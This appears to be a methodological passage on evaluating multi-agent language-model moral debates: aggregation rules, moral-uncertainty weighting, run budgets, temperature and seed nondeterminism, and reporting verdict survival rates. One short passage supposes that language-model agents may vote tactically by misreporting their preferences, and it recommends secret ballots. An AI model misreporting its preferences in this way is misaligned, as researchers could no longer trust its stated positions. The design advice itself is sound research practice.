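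- Pairwise majority: an option wins if, against each rival separately, more than half of the ballots rank it higher. Such an option is called a Condorcet winner, and there may not be one.
- Two-thirds requirement: an option wins only if at least two-thirds of the ballots rank it first. Otherwise there is no verdict.
- Maximising expected choiceworthiness: each moral view rates every option, and the option with the highest weighted average rating wins.

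Suppose a panel of nine must decide when doctors may take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. Option A allows it whenever the triage committee agrees, B allows it only with the family's consent, and C forbids it. Four members rank the options A>B>C, three C>B>A, and two B>C>A.

| Rule | Count | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A 4, C 3, B 2 | A |
| Runoff | B drops out, then C 5, A 4 | C |
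| Borda count | A 8, B 11, C 8 | B |
| Pairwise majority | B beats A 5 to 4 and C 6 to 3 | B |
| Two-thirds of first choices | Needs 6, highest is 4 | None |

B's Borda score is 4 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 11. A has the most first choices, but the other five seats all rank it last, while no seat ranks B last even though it has the fewest first choices. The same finished debate can therefore end in any of the three options or in no verdict, depending on the aggregation rule.

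The rankings alone do not determine expected choiceworthiness. If *c*ᵢ is the weight on moral view *i* and *r*ᵢ(*a*) is that view's rating of option *a*, the expected choiceworthiness of *a* is

EC(*a*) = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ *r*ᵢ(*a*)

Suppose the weights are the shares of seats (4/9, 3/9 and 2/9), and every view rates its favorite option 10 and its least favorite 0. If every view rates its second choice 5, B wins with 6.1, against 4.4 for A and C. This matches the Borda result because the ratings are evenly spaced. If the second choices are rated 1 instead, A wins with 4.4, against 3.6 for C and 3.0 for B. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a researcher using this rule has to collect ratings.

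### Moving one seat

A single agent changing its ranking can alter some of these results and leave others untouched.

| Change to one seat | Plurality | Runoff | Borda | Pairwise majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | A | C | B | B |
| C>B>A becomes B>C>A | A | B | B | B |
| A>B>C becomes C>B>A | C | C | B | B |
| B>C>A becomes A>B>C | A | A | A and B tie | A |

The two-thirds requirement gives no verdict in any row. In the second row, one agent swaps its top two options, which gives B more first choices than C. The runoff therefore eliminates C, and B beats A by 5 to 4.

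Three hand-picked changes could misrepresent how stable each rule is. Each of the nine seats could switch to any of five other rankings, so there are 45 possible changes.

| Rule | Same result | Different winner | Tie or no winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 25 | 8 | 12 |
| Runoff | 19 | 18 | 8 |
| Borda count | 32 | 2 | 11 |
| Pairwise majority | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Two-thirds of first choices | 45 | 0 | 0 |

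On this panel, the runoff is the most fragile rule and the two-thirds requirement is the most stable, though its only stable result is no verdict. These counts treat all 45 changes as equally likely. In a real debate, some are far more likely than others, and repeated runs would show which agents tend to change position.

### When recomputation fails

Recomputing the verdict assumes that the agents would have argued and voted the same way under every rule. That is false if the rule affects how long the debate lasts. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), for instance, agents whose vote ends in a tie discuss for another round and vote again. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes a system that does the same, but adopts the first agent's solution if the rounds run out without a decision. Anyone who sees only the final output would mistake a deadlock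 for a verdict, and that verdict would depend on who spoke first. To avoid both problems, a researcher can run every debate for the same number of rounds, save a private ranking after each, and never show the agents the vote counts.

Agents that know the rule may also vote tactically. In the nine-seat panel, the two agents that prefer B can see that plurality will choose A, their last choice. If both vote for C instead, C wins by 5 to 4. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if at least three options can win, every rule without an element of chance either lets one voter dictate the result or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting its preferences. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether language models exploit such opportunities, but reports only calculated baselines and no results for actual models.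 Until somebody measures this, it is safer to leave the rule out of the prompts and collect the ballots in secret.

The type of ballot may also affect the verdict. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite *LLM Voting* (2024) as evidence that the voting method and the order of the options affect how models vote. A ranking derived from an agent's ratings may therefore differ from the ranking it would give if asked directly. Asking agents for both ratings and a ranking in a few debates would show how often the two conflict.

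*Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) compares voting rules without applying them to the same ballots, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Four agents with different teaching roles voted on which of their replies to send to a simulated student. The agent that encourages students to reflect on their own thinking won 48 percent of turns when the voters divided 25 points among the replies, but 19 percent when they ranked them. Qiu and Gill ran new interactions for each rule, so the gap combines the effects of the rule, the type of ballot, the course of the conversation and chance. A fixed order of priority among the roles also settled up to 14 percent of the final votes, depending on the rule. Applying the point and ranking rules to one set of ballots would have isolated the effect of the counting rule.

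Recomputing the verdict under a different voting rule cannot reproduce a moral parliament, because the rule shapes how the delegates bargain. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, propose that someone unsure which moral theory is right should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence (degree of belief) in it. The delegates may trade votes and propose compromises. The delegates believe that a lottery will choose the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote, so even a small group has bargaining power. The option with the most votes actually wins, which prevents an unpopular option from winning by luck.

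The nine-seat panel shows why saved votes are not enough to test this rule. If the agents all vote for their first choice, the lottery gives A a 44 percent chance, C 33 percent and B 22 percent. Suppose every agent rates its second choice 8 out of 10. The four supporters of A then expect 6.2 from the lottery, the three supporters of C expect 5.1, and the two supporters of B expect 4.9. All nine would do better with B, which every agent rates at least 8, so if they can make a binding deal, B wins unanimously. A plurality count of their original first choices would pick A. Testing the rule therefore requires new debates in which the agents can negotiate.

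### Whether the rule is arbitrary or substantive

The choice of aggregation rule is arbitrary only if the rules are equivalent for the question asked, and much of the literature on moral uncertainty argues that they are not. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) treats moral theories as voters whose votes are weighted in proportion to credence. In one of its cases, a judge is confident that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She can convict (A), order a retrial (B) or acquit (C). She has 35 percent credence in a theory that ranks these A>B>C, 34 percent in one that ranks them B>C>A, and 31 percent in one that ranks them C>B>A.

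The judge's case has the same three rankings as the nine-seat panel, with different weights. Plurality leads to convicting an innocent man, while the Borda count and pairwise majority both lead to the retrial. MacAskill and colleagues also prefer the retrial, because the judge is certain that it is at least the second-best option. Anyone who finds this convincing has a reason to choose B in the ventilator case too.

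MacAskill and colleagues also reject the runoff, because voters can make an option lose by ranking it higher. They object to pairwise methods because extra credence in a theory can change the winner to an option that the theory ranks lower. They describe a military commander with five moral views and four options. When her credence in one view rises from 1/16 to 1/4, the winner under a common pairwise method changes from D to B, although that view ranks D above B. They conclude that the Borda count should be the default when theories only rank the options.

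A Borda count's result depends on which options are listed, which is a weakness for simulated debates. Suppose the nine-seat example gains a near-copy of A, which every agent ranks just below A. With four options, a first choice gets 3 points, and the scores become A 17, B 16, C 13 and the copy 8. A now wins, although no agent has changed its ranking of A, B and C. B still wins by pairwise majority. Zohny's rules 1 and 4 differ only by a bonus point for essential workers, so a Borda count that included both could be distorted in this way.

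The Borda count ignores any information the views give about how much better one option is than another. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness uses this information, and MacAskill and colleagues favor this rule when the ratings are comparable across theories. Ratings often do not seem comparable. For example, a theory based on rights may forbid killing one person to save fifty, while utilitarianism requires it, and there is no obvious common unit for comparing what is at stake under each theory.

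The choice of unit can determine the verdict. In the nine-seat example with second choices rated 5, B wins. If ratings under the view that ranks C first are on a scale of 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, with the same relative spacing, C wins with 34.4, against 21.1 for B and 4.4 for A.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, respond to this problem by arguing for a principle of proportional say, under which a theory's influence should depend only on its credence, not on the size of the numbers used to express the theory. In one version, each theory gets an equal budget of votes to spend over a series of decisions, and its votes are multiplied by its credence. They found that this invites tactical voting. A theory that slightly prefers A to B may spend its whole budget on A, so a compromise that is no theory's first choice can never win.

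Their alternative, variance voting, leaves no room for tactics because it converts each theory's ratings directly into votes. For a single decision, it subtracts the theory's average rating *μ*ᵢ and divides by the standard deviation *σ*ᵢ, a measure of how spread out the ratings are:

*z*ᵢ(*a*) = (*r*ᵢ(*a*) − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ

An agent that rates three options 6, 5 and 4 then has the same influence as one that rates them 10, 5 and 0. This helps if the first agent is merely cautious with numbers, but the conversion exaggerates the agent's concern if it holds a moral view on which the choice is unimportant. A researcher cannot tell from a language model's ratings which explanation is right, and so should compute the verdict both with and without the conversion.

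Rules that avoid comparisons between theories have another drawback. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that such rules, including the Borda count and variance normalisation, can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory. This objection matters more for a panel that sets many policies than for a single ventilator decision.

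The weights are also open to dispute. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, interpret them as the share of people who support each theory, but argue that they should also depend on the situation. In their example, a firefighting robot can save either a patient or a supply of insulin. Because the robot cannot reliably predict whether more insulin will arrive, they give utilitarianism less weight when judging the option of saving the insulin. When weights differ between options, maximising expected choiceworthiness can rule out the option that is best according to every theory. Szabo and Modgil accept this consequence, but others may see it as a reason to keep the weights fixed.

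Statistics cannot settle these disagreements. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) tests each rule's consistency by splitting the ballots into two groups and comparing the results. In 21 of 25 political elections, at least one rule gave identical results for both groups, but it was not always the same rule. Nine ballots are too few for this test, and a consistent rule may still be unfair to minorities.

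When a researcher makes a claim about what a mixed panel of moral views supports, the choice of aggregation rule is substantive, or at least disputed, so the researcher should report a separate result for each rule. Some details of a rule are still arbitrary, such as breaking ties in alphabetical order. If a verdict depends on such a detail, the researcher should report a tie.

### Reporting agreement and margins

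Aggregation rules often agree even on rankings unrelated to moral debate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) treats real-world rankings, including sports results, music charts and city rankings, as elections. Plurality and the Borda count picked the same winner in 74 percent of them. A Condorcet winner existed in 86 percent of the elections, and the rules usually chose it. In elections without one, agreement fell by 27 to 48 percentage points for nearly every pair of rules.

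*Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) shows that, with three options and a very large electorate, plurality and Borda pick the same winner 82 percent of the time if every possible division of the voters among the six rankings is equally likely. This figure is not an exact benchmark for a panel of nine agents, but agreement in about 80 percent of debates would not be remarkable.

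The researcher should compare the rules within each run, because totals can hide disagreement. If two rules each return B in 60 of 100 runs, they may agree on B in anywhere from 20 to 60 of them. A table with one row and one column per rule can show the share of runs in which each pair returns the same verdict, with ties and "no verdict" listed separately. A summary such as "five of six rules chose B" is less useful, because near-duplicate rules distort it just as near-duplicate persona wordings distort a survival rate. For example, instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, so with three options it is the same as the runoff except in how it handles ties.

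Each verdict also needs a margin of victory. The raw gap is easy to read but not comparable between rules, since a lead of three Borda points is not equivalent to a lead of three votes. A common measure is the smallest number of seats that would have to change their ballots to alter the result. In the nine-seat example, this margin is one seat for plurality, the runoff, the Borda count and pairwise majority, even though Borda has the largest raw gap. It is two seats for the two-thirds requirement, because A needs two more first choices. When several rules have the same margin, the share of single-seat changes that would alter the result helps distinguish them.

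A margin shows how close the vote was in one run, but not how likely another run is to end differently. Agents that share a base model may change their votes together, so a lead of three seats can disappear in a single rerun. Researchers should therefore publish the margins from every run, along with the rankings and ratings, so that readers can apply other aggregation rules themselves.

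## Planning the runs: repetitions, sampling and cost

Most changes to the settings require new debates, and each specification needs several runs because chance alone can change its verdict. The total number of debates is the number of specifications multiplied by the number of runs for each, so on a limited budget, testing more specifications means running each one fewer times.

### Repeating the default specification

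The researcher should first measure the noise floor by running one specification many times unchanged. The natural choice is the default specification behind the original claim. If 54 of 60 runs end in rule 2, the reference verdict, and six end in rule 3, the verdict differs from the reference in 10 percent of runs.

A study that compares one default run with one altered run needs a different noise floor, because either run could be the unusual one. It should use the share of pairs of repeats that disagree, which is 2 × 54 × 6 / (60 × 59), or 18.3 percent. If a new persona wording flips 18 percent of verdicts in such a comparison, chance alone could explain it.

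The researcher should spread the repeats over the whole experiment and mix them at random with the other specifications. If all the default debates run on Monday and all the altered ones on Friday, a change in the service between those days will look like an effect of the setting. Specifications other than the default need repeats too, because an evenly split panel will vary more from run to run than one with a clear majority.

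### How many runs are enough

If every run has the same probability *p* of departing from the reference verdict, independently of the others, then *n* runs contain no departure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that is still compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs without a flip | True flip rate could be as high as |
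|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For 20 or more runs, 3/*n* is a good approximation. A debate that changes its verdict one time in eight would still produce 20 identical verdicts about 7 percent of the time, so that result is not conclusive.

When some runs do flip, a small sample gives only a rough estimate of how often each result occurs. If 8 of 10 runs return rule 2, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is 44 to 97 percent. If 80 of 100 do, it is 71 to 87 percent. Comparing two specifications takes more runs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 90 and 50 percent, a researcher needs about 20 runs of each specification. Detecting a difference between 90 and 80 percent takes about 200 runs of each.

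### The full grid and its cost

Suppose three agents debate for three rounds, and the researcher wants to try every combination of five persona wordings, three temperatures, all six speaking orders and four seat allocations. That makes 5 × 3 × 6 × 4 = 360 specifications. Running each one ten times produces 3,600 debates. Each debate takes nine model calls, so the total is 32,400 calls. Using a model to judge every transcript would add another 3,600.

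Ten runs provide little information about any single specification, but the whole grid provides much more about each setting. Every wording appears in 720 debates, combined equally often with every option for the other settings, so the researcher can compare two wordings quite precisely. Since the seat allocation is disputed, each of the four allocations needs its own result, based on 90 specifications and 900 debates.

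The cost depends mainly on how much the agents read and write. If each prompt contains 1,000 tokens of instructions and dilemma, each speech is 400 tokens long, and every agent reads all the earlier speeches, one debate uses 23,400 input tokens and 3,600 output tokens. Anthropic's *Migration guide* lists the model Claude Opus 5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so a debate would cost about 21 cents and 3,600 debates about $745. But Claude Opus 5 reasons before answering by default, and Anthropic bills that reasoning as output. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning per call, the total would be about $1,555.

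Anthropic (2024) introduced batch processing at half price for users who can wait for their answers. A whole debate cannot go into one batch, because each speech depends on the earlier ones, but a researcher can submit the first speech of all 3,600 debates together, then the second, and so on. Human checking may cost more than the model, since checking 5 percent of the transcripts at 15 minutes each takes 45 hours.

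Debates cost more than independent answers. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran more than 5,500 debates and control runs with 23 small models, on tasks such as arithmetic and general knowledge. Debates with three agents and three rounds used 3.4 times as many tokens as nine independent answers and took 1.6 times as long, mostly because the agents reread one another's answers in every round. Nearly all of the improvement in accuracy came from the first exchange of answers. If moral verdicts also settle that early, a pilot with two rounds could save a lot of money, but researchers would have to test this, since accuracy on arithmetic may be a poor guide to when moral verdicts settle.

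### Cheaper designs

Changing one setting at a time from the default requires the fewest runs of the common designs. With the options above, it needs 15 specifications, the default and 14 alternatives. This is enough to show whether a published verdict depends on, say, the speaking order. It cannot detect interactions between settings, and it leaves 345 of the 360 combinations untried.

Rohr and Nardini (2025) make the same criticism of the Morris method, a well-known version of this design, in their paper on simulated tumours, *A novel sensitivity analysis method for agent-based models*. The criticism is slightly unfair because the Morris method changes one setting at a time from several starting points. If a change has a large effect from one starting point and none from another, the settings probably interact, provided there are enough repeats to rule out chance.

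A fractional factorial design varies all the settings together but runs only a carefully chosen part of the grid. In its simplest form, each setting has two options, so four settings give 16 combinations. The table shows a balanced half of them.

| Wording | Temperature | Order | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 | Original | One per view |
| New | 0.7 | Original | Two for one view |
| Original | 1.0 | Original | Two for one view |
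| New | 1.0 | Original | One per view |
| Original | 0.7 | Reversed | Two for one view |
| New | 0.7 | Reversed | One per view |
| Original | 1.0 | Reversed | One per view |
| New | 1.0 | Reversed | Two for one view |

Each wording appears in four rows and is paired twice with every option of every other setting, so the other settings cannot distort the average difference between the wordings unless three of them interact. Interactions between two settings are harder to identify because whenever wording and temperature are both original or both changed, order and seats are also both original or both changed. If the results show an interaction, the researcher cannot tell which pair produced it without running the other eight combinations.

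This design suits a first look at many settings, but it does not work well for the example grid. For every pair of options to appear equally often, the number of specifications must be divisible by the number of combinations for each pair of settings (15, 30, 20, 18, 12 and 24). The smallest such number is 360, the size of the full grid. The researcher must either reduce each setting to two options or accept a design that is only roughly balanced.

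Random sampling is simpler. The researcher draws, say, 60 of the 360 specifications at random, and their average survival rate estimates the average for the whole grid. This also works for very large grids, because precision depends on sample size and hardly at all on grid size. But one wording may, by chance, appear in only five of the sampled specifications.

Latin hypercube sampling prevents uneven coverage of individual settings. For a numerical setting such as temperature, it divides the range into as many slices as there are samples and draws one value from each. For settings with a few fixed options, the equivalent is to use each option equally often and shuffle the combinations. In a sample of 60, each wording then appears 12 times, each temperature 20 times, each speaking order 10 times and each seat allocation 15 times. Some pairs of options may still be missing.

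Some variance-based methods need their own sampling schemes, which save work only when there are many settings. Rohr and Nardini varied ten parameters of their tumour model, and a full grid with 11 values of each would have had almost 26 billion combinations. Testing the parameters in pairs took 5,445 combinations, or 54,450 simulations at ten runs each. Saltelli's scheme, which varies all ten parameters together, used 6,144 combinations. With only four settings, the same scheme would still use 3,072 combinations, so a debate researcher might as well run the full grid.

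The last way to save money is to concentrate extra runs where the verdict is close. Suppose the claim is that rule 2 wins more than half the time. A specification in which it wins 10 of 10 runs needs few extra runs, while one in which it wins 6 of 10 needs more. Some cases will stay unresolved, since even 60 wins in 100 runs gives a confidence interval of 49.7 to 69.7 percent, which includes 50 percent. The plan therefore needs a maximum number of runs as well as a rule for adding them. Without such a rule, a researcher can keep running debates until the result looks right and then stop. The overall average must weight each specification equally, however many runs it received, or the close cases will dominate.

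The table compares the full grid with four ways of spending 600 debates.

| Design | Specifications and runs | Debates | Model calls | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 360 × 10 | 3,600 | 32,400 | There are few settings and interactions matter |
| One setting at a time | 15 × 40 | 600 | 5,400 | The claim is about one default setup |
| Half fraction, two options each | 8 × 75 | 600 | 5,400 | The researcher is looking for the most influential settings |
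| Latin hypercube sample | 60 × 10 | 600 | 5,400 | The aim is an average over a large grid |
| Sample, then extra runs | 60 × 5, plus 300 where close | 600 | 5,400 | The claim has a threshold |

For the same money, the half fraction compares wordings much more precisely than changing one setting at a time, because it has 300 runs per wording instead of 40. If the true survival rate is about 80 percent, the standard error of the difference between two wordings is about 3 points in the half fraction and about 9 points when the researcher changes one setting at a time.

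### More specifications or more repeats

If the aim is only an average over the whole grid, more specifications are better than more repeats. If the aim is to find out how much the specifications differ from one another, too few repeats will exaggerate the differences. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*, give the size of this error for simulations in general. With *N* runs per specification, the expected variance between the observed averages is

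*V* + *W*/*N*

where *V* is the true variance between specifications and *W* is the average variance between single runs of the same specification. Suppose every specification has the same 80 percent survival rate, so that *V* is 0 and *W* is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With ten runs each, the observed rates will still have a variance of 0.016, which is a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points.

Zhang and Chen also work out the best division of a fixed budget for someone who uses the observed variance without correction. The best division depends on how much of the total variation comes from the settings. The figures below apply their formula to 3,600 debates, assuming the true survival rates follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

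| Share of variation due to settings | Specifications | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 | 109 |
| 20% | 93 | 39 |
| 50% | 235 | 15 |

When the settings matter little, it takes many repeats to distinguish their effect from noise. Nobody knows in advance how much of the variation comes from the settings, so Zhang and Chen recommend a pilot that runs each sampled specification twice. They find that a tenth of the budget is enough for the pilot, which here would be 360 debates, two for each of 180 specifications.

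A researcher can also estimate *W*/*N* from the repeats and subtract it, which allows fewer repeats and more specifications. However, according to Zhang and Chen, Latin hypercube sampling improves the uncorrected estimate but can undermine corrected ones unless the number of repeats grows with the budget.

### Temperature zero

Some researchers set the temperature to 0 to avoid repeating runs, which is risky because the same prompt can still produce different answers. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a large open model responded to the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens" and 8 in "New York City", and other differences followed later.

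The differences came from rounding, which varies with the number of requests the server processes together. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the relevant routines with versions that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, a fixed workload took 42 seconds with the best of these versions, compared with 26 normally. Researchers who run an open model on their own hardware can also use these slower routines, but users of commercial services usually cannot.

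The effect is greatest when the model is undecided. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured it on several types of hardware and found that it matters for tokens with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8, but hardly at all for those near 0 or 1. A vote for rule 2 with a probability of 0.99 is therefore safe from rounding itself, but changes in the earlier speeches can still alter it. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, reports that reasoning models vary most, because an early difference can grow over a long chain of reasoning.

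*M-GATE* says that accuracy varies by a few points across repeated runs at fixed settings, while *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) says that it can fluctuate by double-digit percentages at temperature 0. Both cite research by Atil and colleagues, so the higher figure probably describes the worst cases.

Even where it works perfectly, temperature 0 can also make a close decision look unanimous. An agent that would vote for rule 2 with a probability of 0.6 always votes for it at temperature 0. *GYROval* recounts a similar warning by Miller, in which moving from temperature 1 to 0 tripled the variance of an estimate, from 1/12 to 1/4. Those figures fit a set of true-or-false questions on which the model's probability of answering "true" is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, each of those probabilities becomes 0 or 1.

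Many newer models no longer let users set the temperature. Claude Opus 5 rejects any request with a temperature other than the default. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5 does not let users set it either, so the researchers ran their task three times to measure the variation. The success rate was close to 96 percent every time, even though the number of valid test cases varied between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements.

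According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the model accepts a custom temperature but ignores it, so the researcher sees no error message. Anyone who ran the example grid on this model would pay for three temperatures, get three copies of the same condition and conclude that the verdict is robust to temperature. Without the temperature setting, the grid has 120 specifications. Researchers who want to vary temperature should use a model that supports it and check that a higher temperature produces more varied text.

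### Seeds

Commercial services don't guarantee that setting a seed will reproduce a response. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes this as a best effort, and OpenAI describes its own seed the same way. OpenAI also returns a system fingerprint, a code that changes when the company alters its servers in ways that may affect the output. Microsoft warns that responses still vary fairly often even when the seed and fingerprint are the same. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that the company is phasing out the seed in its older interface and has left it out of the newer one.

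Even a reliable seed keeps chance events matched between two debate conditions only briefly. In many other simulations, a shared seed exposes both conditions to the same chance events, so any remaining difference comes from the condition, which is what some researchers want. In a debate, each random number selects one token, so if a new persona wording makes the first speech one token longer, every later number selects a token at a different point in the debate. Even at the same point, the two models are choosing from different probabilities because they have read different text. Once the speeches differ, runs with a shared seed are no better matched than runs with different seeds.

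Researchers can also give every condition the same problems and compare the results problem by problem, as Ferreira and colleagues did. If a setting, such as the order of the final speeches, takes effect only late in a debate, researchers can save one transcript up to that point and continue it several times under each option.

### Changing models and hidden differences

*Stochastic CHAOS* notes that providers may replace a model without changing its name, so a model may change during the experiment. Some names only point to another model. For example, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* explains that requests for "gpt-5.6" go to "gpt-5.6-sol". Researchers should request the most specific version available, record the version named in each response, and finish the runs within a short period. The repeats of the default specification, spread over that period, will help reveal a change.

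Results can become impossible to reproduce when a company retires the model that produced them. Sachdeva and van Nuenen used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in their Reddit debates, and Anthropic retired it in February 2026, although researchers can apply for continued access (*Claude Platform*, 2026). OpenAI has announced shutdown dates even for model versions with a fixed date in their names. Researchers can avoid this risk only by using an open model and saving its files.

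Other differences come from the design itself. If all the debates with the original persona wording ran at temperature 0.7 and all those with the new wording at 1.0, no analysis can separate the effect of wording from that of temperature. Length is easier to overlook, because a new wording is often longer too. OpenAI found that shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 percent in a sample of its own coding tests. Length may affect moral debates differently, but a researcher can test this by comparing a long and a short version of each wording.

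Ferreira and colleagues found that giving agents three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 4.3 points compared with debates without personas. Someone who compared only varied personas with none might have attributed the drop to the variety rather than to the presence of personas. The agents in their ordinary debates also had slightly different temperatures, but the researchers tested this separately and found no significant effect on independent answers.

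Long debates can also exceed the amount of text that a model can read at once. In the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, this happened without any error message, and correcting it raised debate's score from 1.8 points below independent sampling to the same level. In a moral debate, losing the opening speeches could be mistaken for an advantage of speaking last. Researchers can catch this by logging the length of every prompt and comparing it with the model's limit.

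### One dilemma or several

The number of dilemmas needed depends on how general the claim is. The claim that this panel picks rule 2 in this ventilator case can be tested on that case alone. A claim about moral debates in general, such as that speaking order rarely changes their verdicts, needs many dilemmas, because even thousands of runs on one dilemma cannot show whether the claim holds for others.

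Suppose changing the speaking order flips 20 percent of verdicts on average, but the rate varies between dilemmas with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The table shows the standard error of the estimated average for different ways of dividing 600 comparisons of the two orders among dilemmas.

| Dilemmas | Comparisons on each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 20.0 points |
| 10 | 60 | 6.5 points |
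| 60 | 10 | 2.9 points |
| 600 | 1 | 1.6 points |

Using as many dilemmas as possible gives the best estimate of the average effect of order. But with one comparison per dilemma, as in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's single-run design, nobody can tell whether a flip on a particular dilemma was due to order or chance. Sixty dilemmas with ten comparisons each is a reasonable compromise for learning both how often order matters and for which kinds of dilemma.

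The dilemmas must also represent the cases that the claim covers. Sixty versions of a ventilator shortage amount to little more than one dilemma, and sixty posts on which people disagree sharply will probably give a higher flip rate than sixty chosen at random. Running the full grid on all sixty dilemmas would take 216,000 debates, so a researcher making a general claim should test each dilemma on its own small random sample of specifications.

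## Computing and reporting how often the verdict survives

Honest summaries of how well the reference verdict held up can give very different impressions of the same runs, as this invented example shows. A researcher tests whether verdict A survives changes to three settings with two options each: the panel (P1 or P2), the speaking order (O1 or O2) and the persona wording (W1 or W2). This gives eight specifications, each with 20 runs.

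| Runs won by A | Survival rate | 95% interval | P1 | P2 | O1 | O2 | W1 | W2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 30% | 12–54% | | ● | | ● | | ● |
| 7 of 20 | 35% | 15–59% | | ● | | ● | ● | |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 46–88% | | ● | ● | | | ● |
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 51–91% | | ● | ● | | ● | |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 56–94% | ● | | | ● | | ● |
| 17 of 20 | 85% | 62–97% | ● | | | ● | ● | |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68–99% | ● | | ● | | | ● |
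| 19 of 20 | 95% | 75–100% | ● | | ● | | ● | |

This table is a specification curve turned on its side. The rates rise in small steps except for a jump from 35 to 70 percent. Both specifications below the jump combine P2 with O2. The marks for wording alternate all the way down, which suggests that wording matters little.

### Several survival rates from the same runs

If *k*ₛ of the *n*ₛ runs of specification *s* end in A, its survival rate is *p*ₛ = *k*ₛ/*n*ₛ. With *S* specifications, a researcher could report any of these figures:

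- The average survival rate, (1/*S*) Σ *p*ₛ, is 70 percent. Every specification has 20 runs, so this is also the share of all runs that A wins (112 of 160).
- The share of specifications in which A wins more than half the runs is six of eight, or 75 percent.
- With P1, A wins the majority in all four specifications and 87.5 percent of runs. With P2, it wins the majority in two of four and 52.5 percent of runs.
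- The lowest survival rate is 30 percent.

The average is the chance that a single run of one of the eight specifications, picked at random, will give A. When some specifications have more runs than others, this can differ from A's share of all runs. If the researcher added 80 runs to each of the two specifications where A wins least often and their rates stayed the same, A would win 51 percent of all runs, but the average over specifications would still be 70 percent.

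The share of specifications that favor A depends on the threshold. A wins more than half the runs in six of the eight specifications, but at least 80 percent in only four. The share also counts narrow and large majorities equally. The 95 percent interval for A's win rate lies entirely above one half in only five specifications, and the other three are unresolved.

In published multiverse analyses, far more specifications can keep the original direction than give a clear result. Gao and Xiao report both shares for ten papers. In one paper, 95 percent of the valid specifications kept the published direction, but only 3 percent were also statistically significant. Linde and colleagues reran a study of news coverage of China in 144 ways. Every estimate was positive, as in the original, but some of the 95 percent intervals included zero.

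The lowest rate is useful because an average can hide a complete reversal, but it exaggerates how bad the worst case is. If all eight specifications had a true survival rate of 70 percent, the lowest of the eight observed rates would be about 55 percent on average. A researcher can correct for this by running the worst specification again and reporting the rate from the new runs alone.

The separate figures for the two panels matter most because panel composition is a disputed setting, while speaking order and wording are arbitrary for most claims. With P1, the verdict survives every arbitrary change. With P2, A wins 72.5 percent of runs under one speaking order and 32.5 percent under the other, so the majority verdict depends on who speaks first. Reporting only the 70 percent would conceal this.

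### Dividing the variation among the settings

To measure how much each setting contributes, the researcher can score a run as 1 if it ends in A and 0 otherwise. The variance of these scores across all runs is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variance within a specification is *p*ₛ(1 − *p*ₛ), which averages 0.1575 over the eight specifications. This part is due to chance, because only the random draws differ between runs of the same specification. The remaining 0.0525 is the variance of the eight survival rates.

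Because the design is balanced, the variance of 0.0525 can be split into non-overlapping parts. P1 averages 87.5 percent and P2 52.5 percent, each 17.5 points from the overall mean, so the panel accounts for 0.175² = 0.0306 of the variance. The two speaking orders average 82.5 and 57.5 percent, and the two wordings 72.5 and 67.5 percent.

The remaining contribution comes from the interaction between panel and order. If their effects added up, P2 with O2 would have a survival rate of 70 − 17.5 − 12.5 = 40 percent, but its rate is 32.5 percent. The other three combinations of panel and order also differ from the sum of the effects by 7.5 points in one direction or the other, so the interaction contributes 0.075² = 0.0056.

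| Source | Variance | Share of all variation | Share of variation between specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance within specifications | 0.1575 | 75.0% | |
| Panel | 0.0306 | 14.6% | 58.3% |
| Speaking order | 0.0156 | 7.4% | 29.8% |
| Wording | 0.0006 | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Panel with order | 0.0056 | 2.7% | 10.7% |
| Total | 0.2100 | 100% | 100% |

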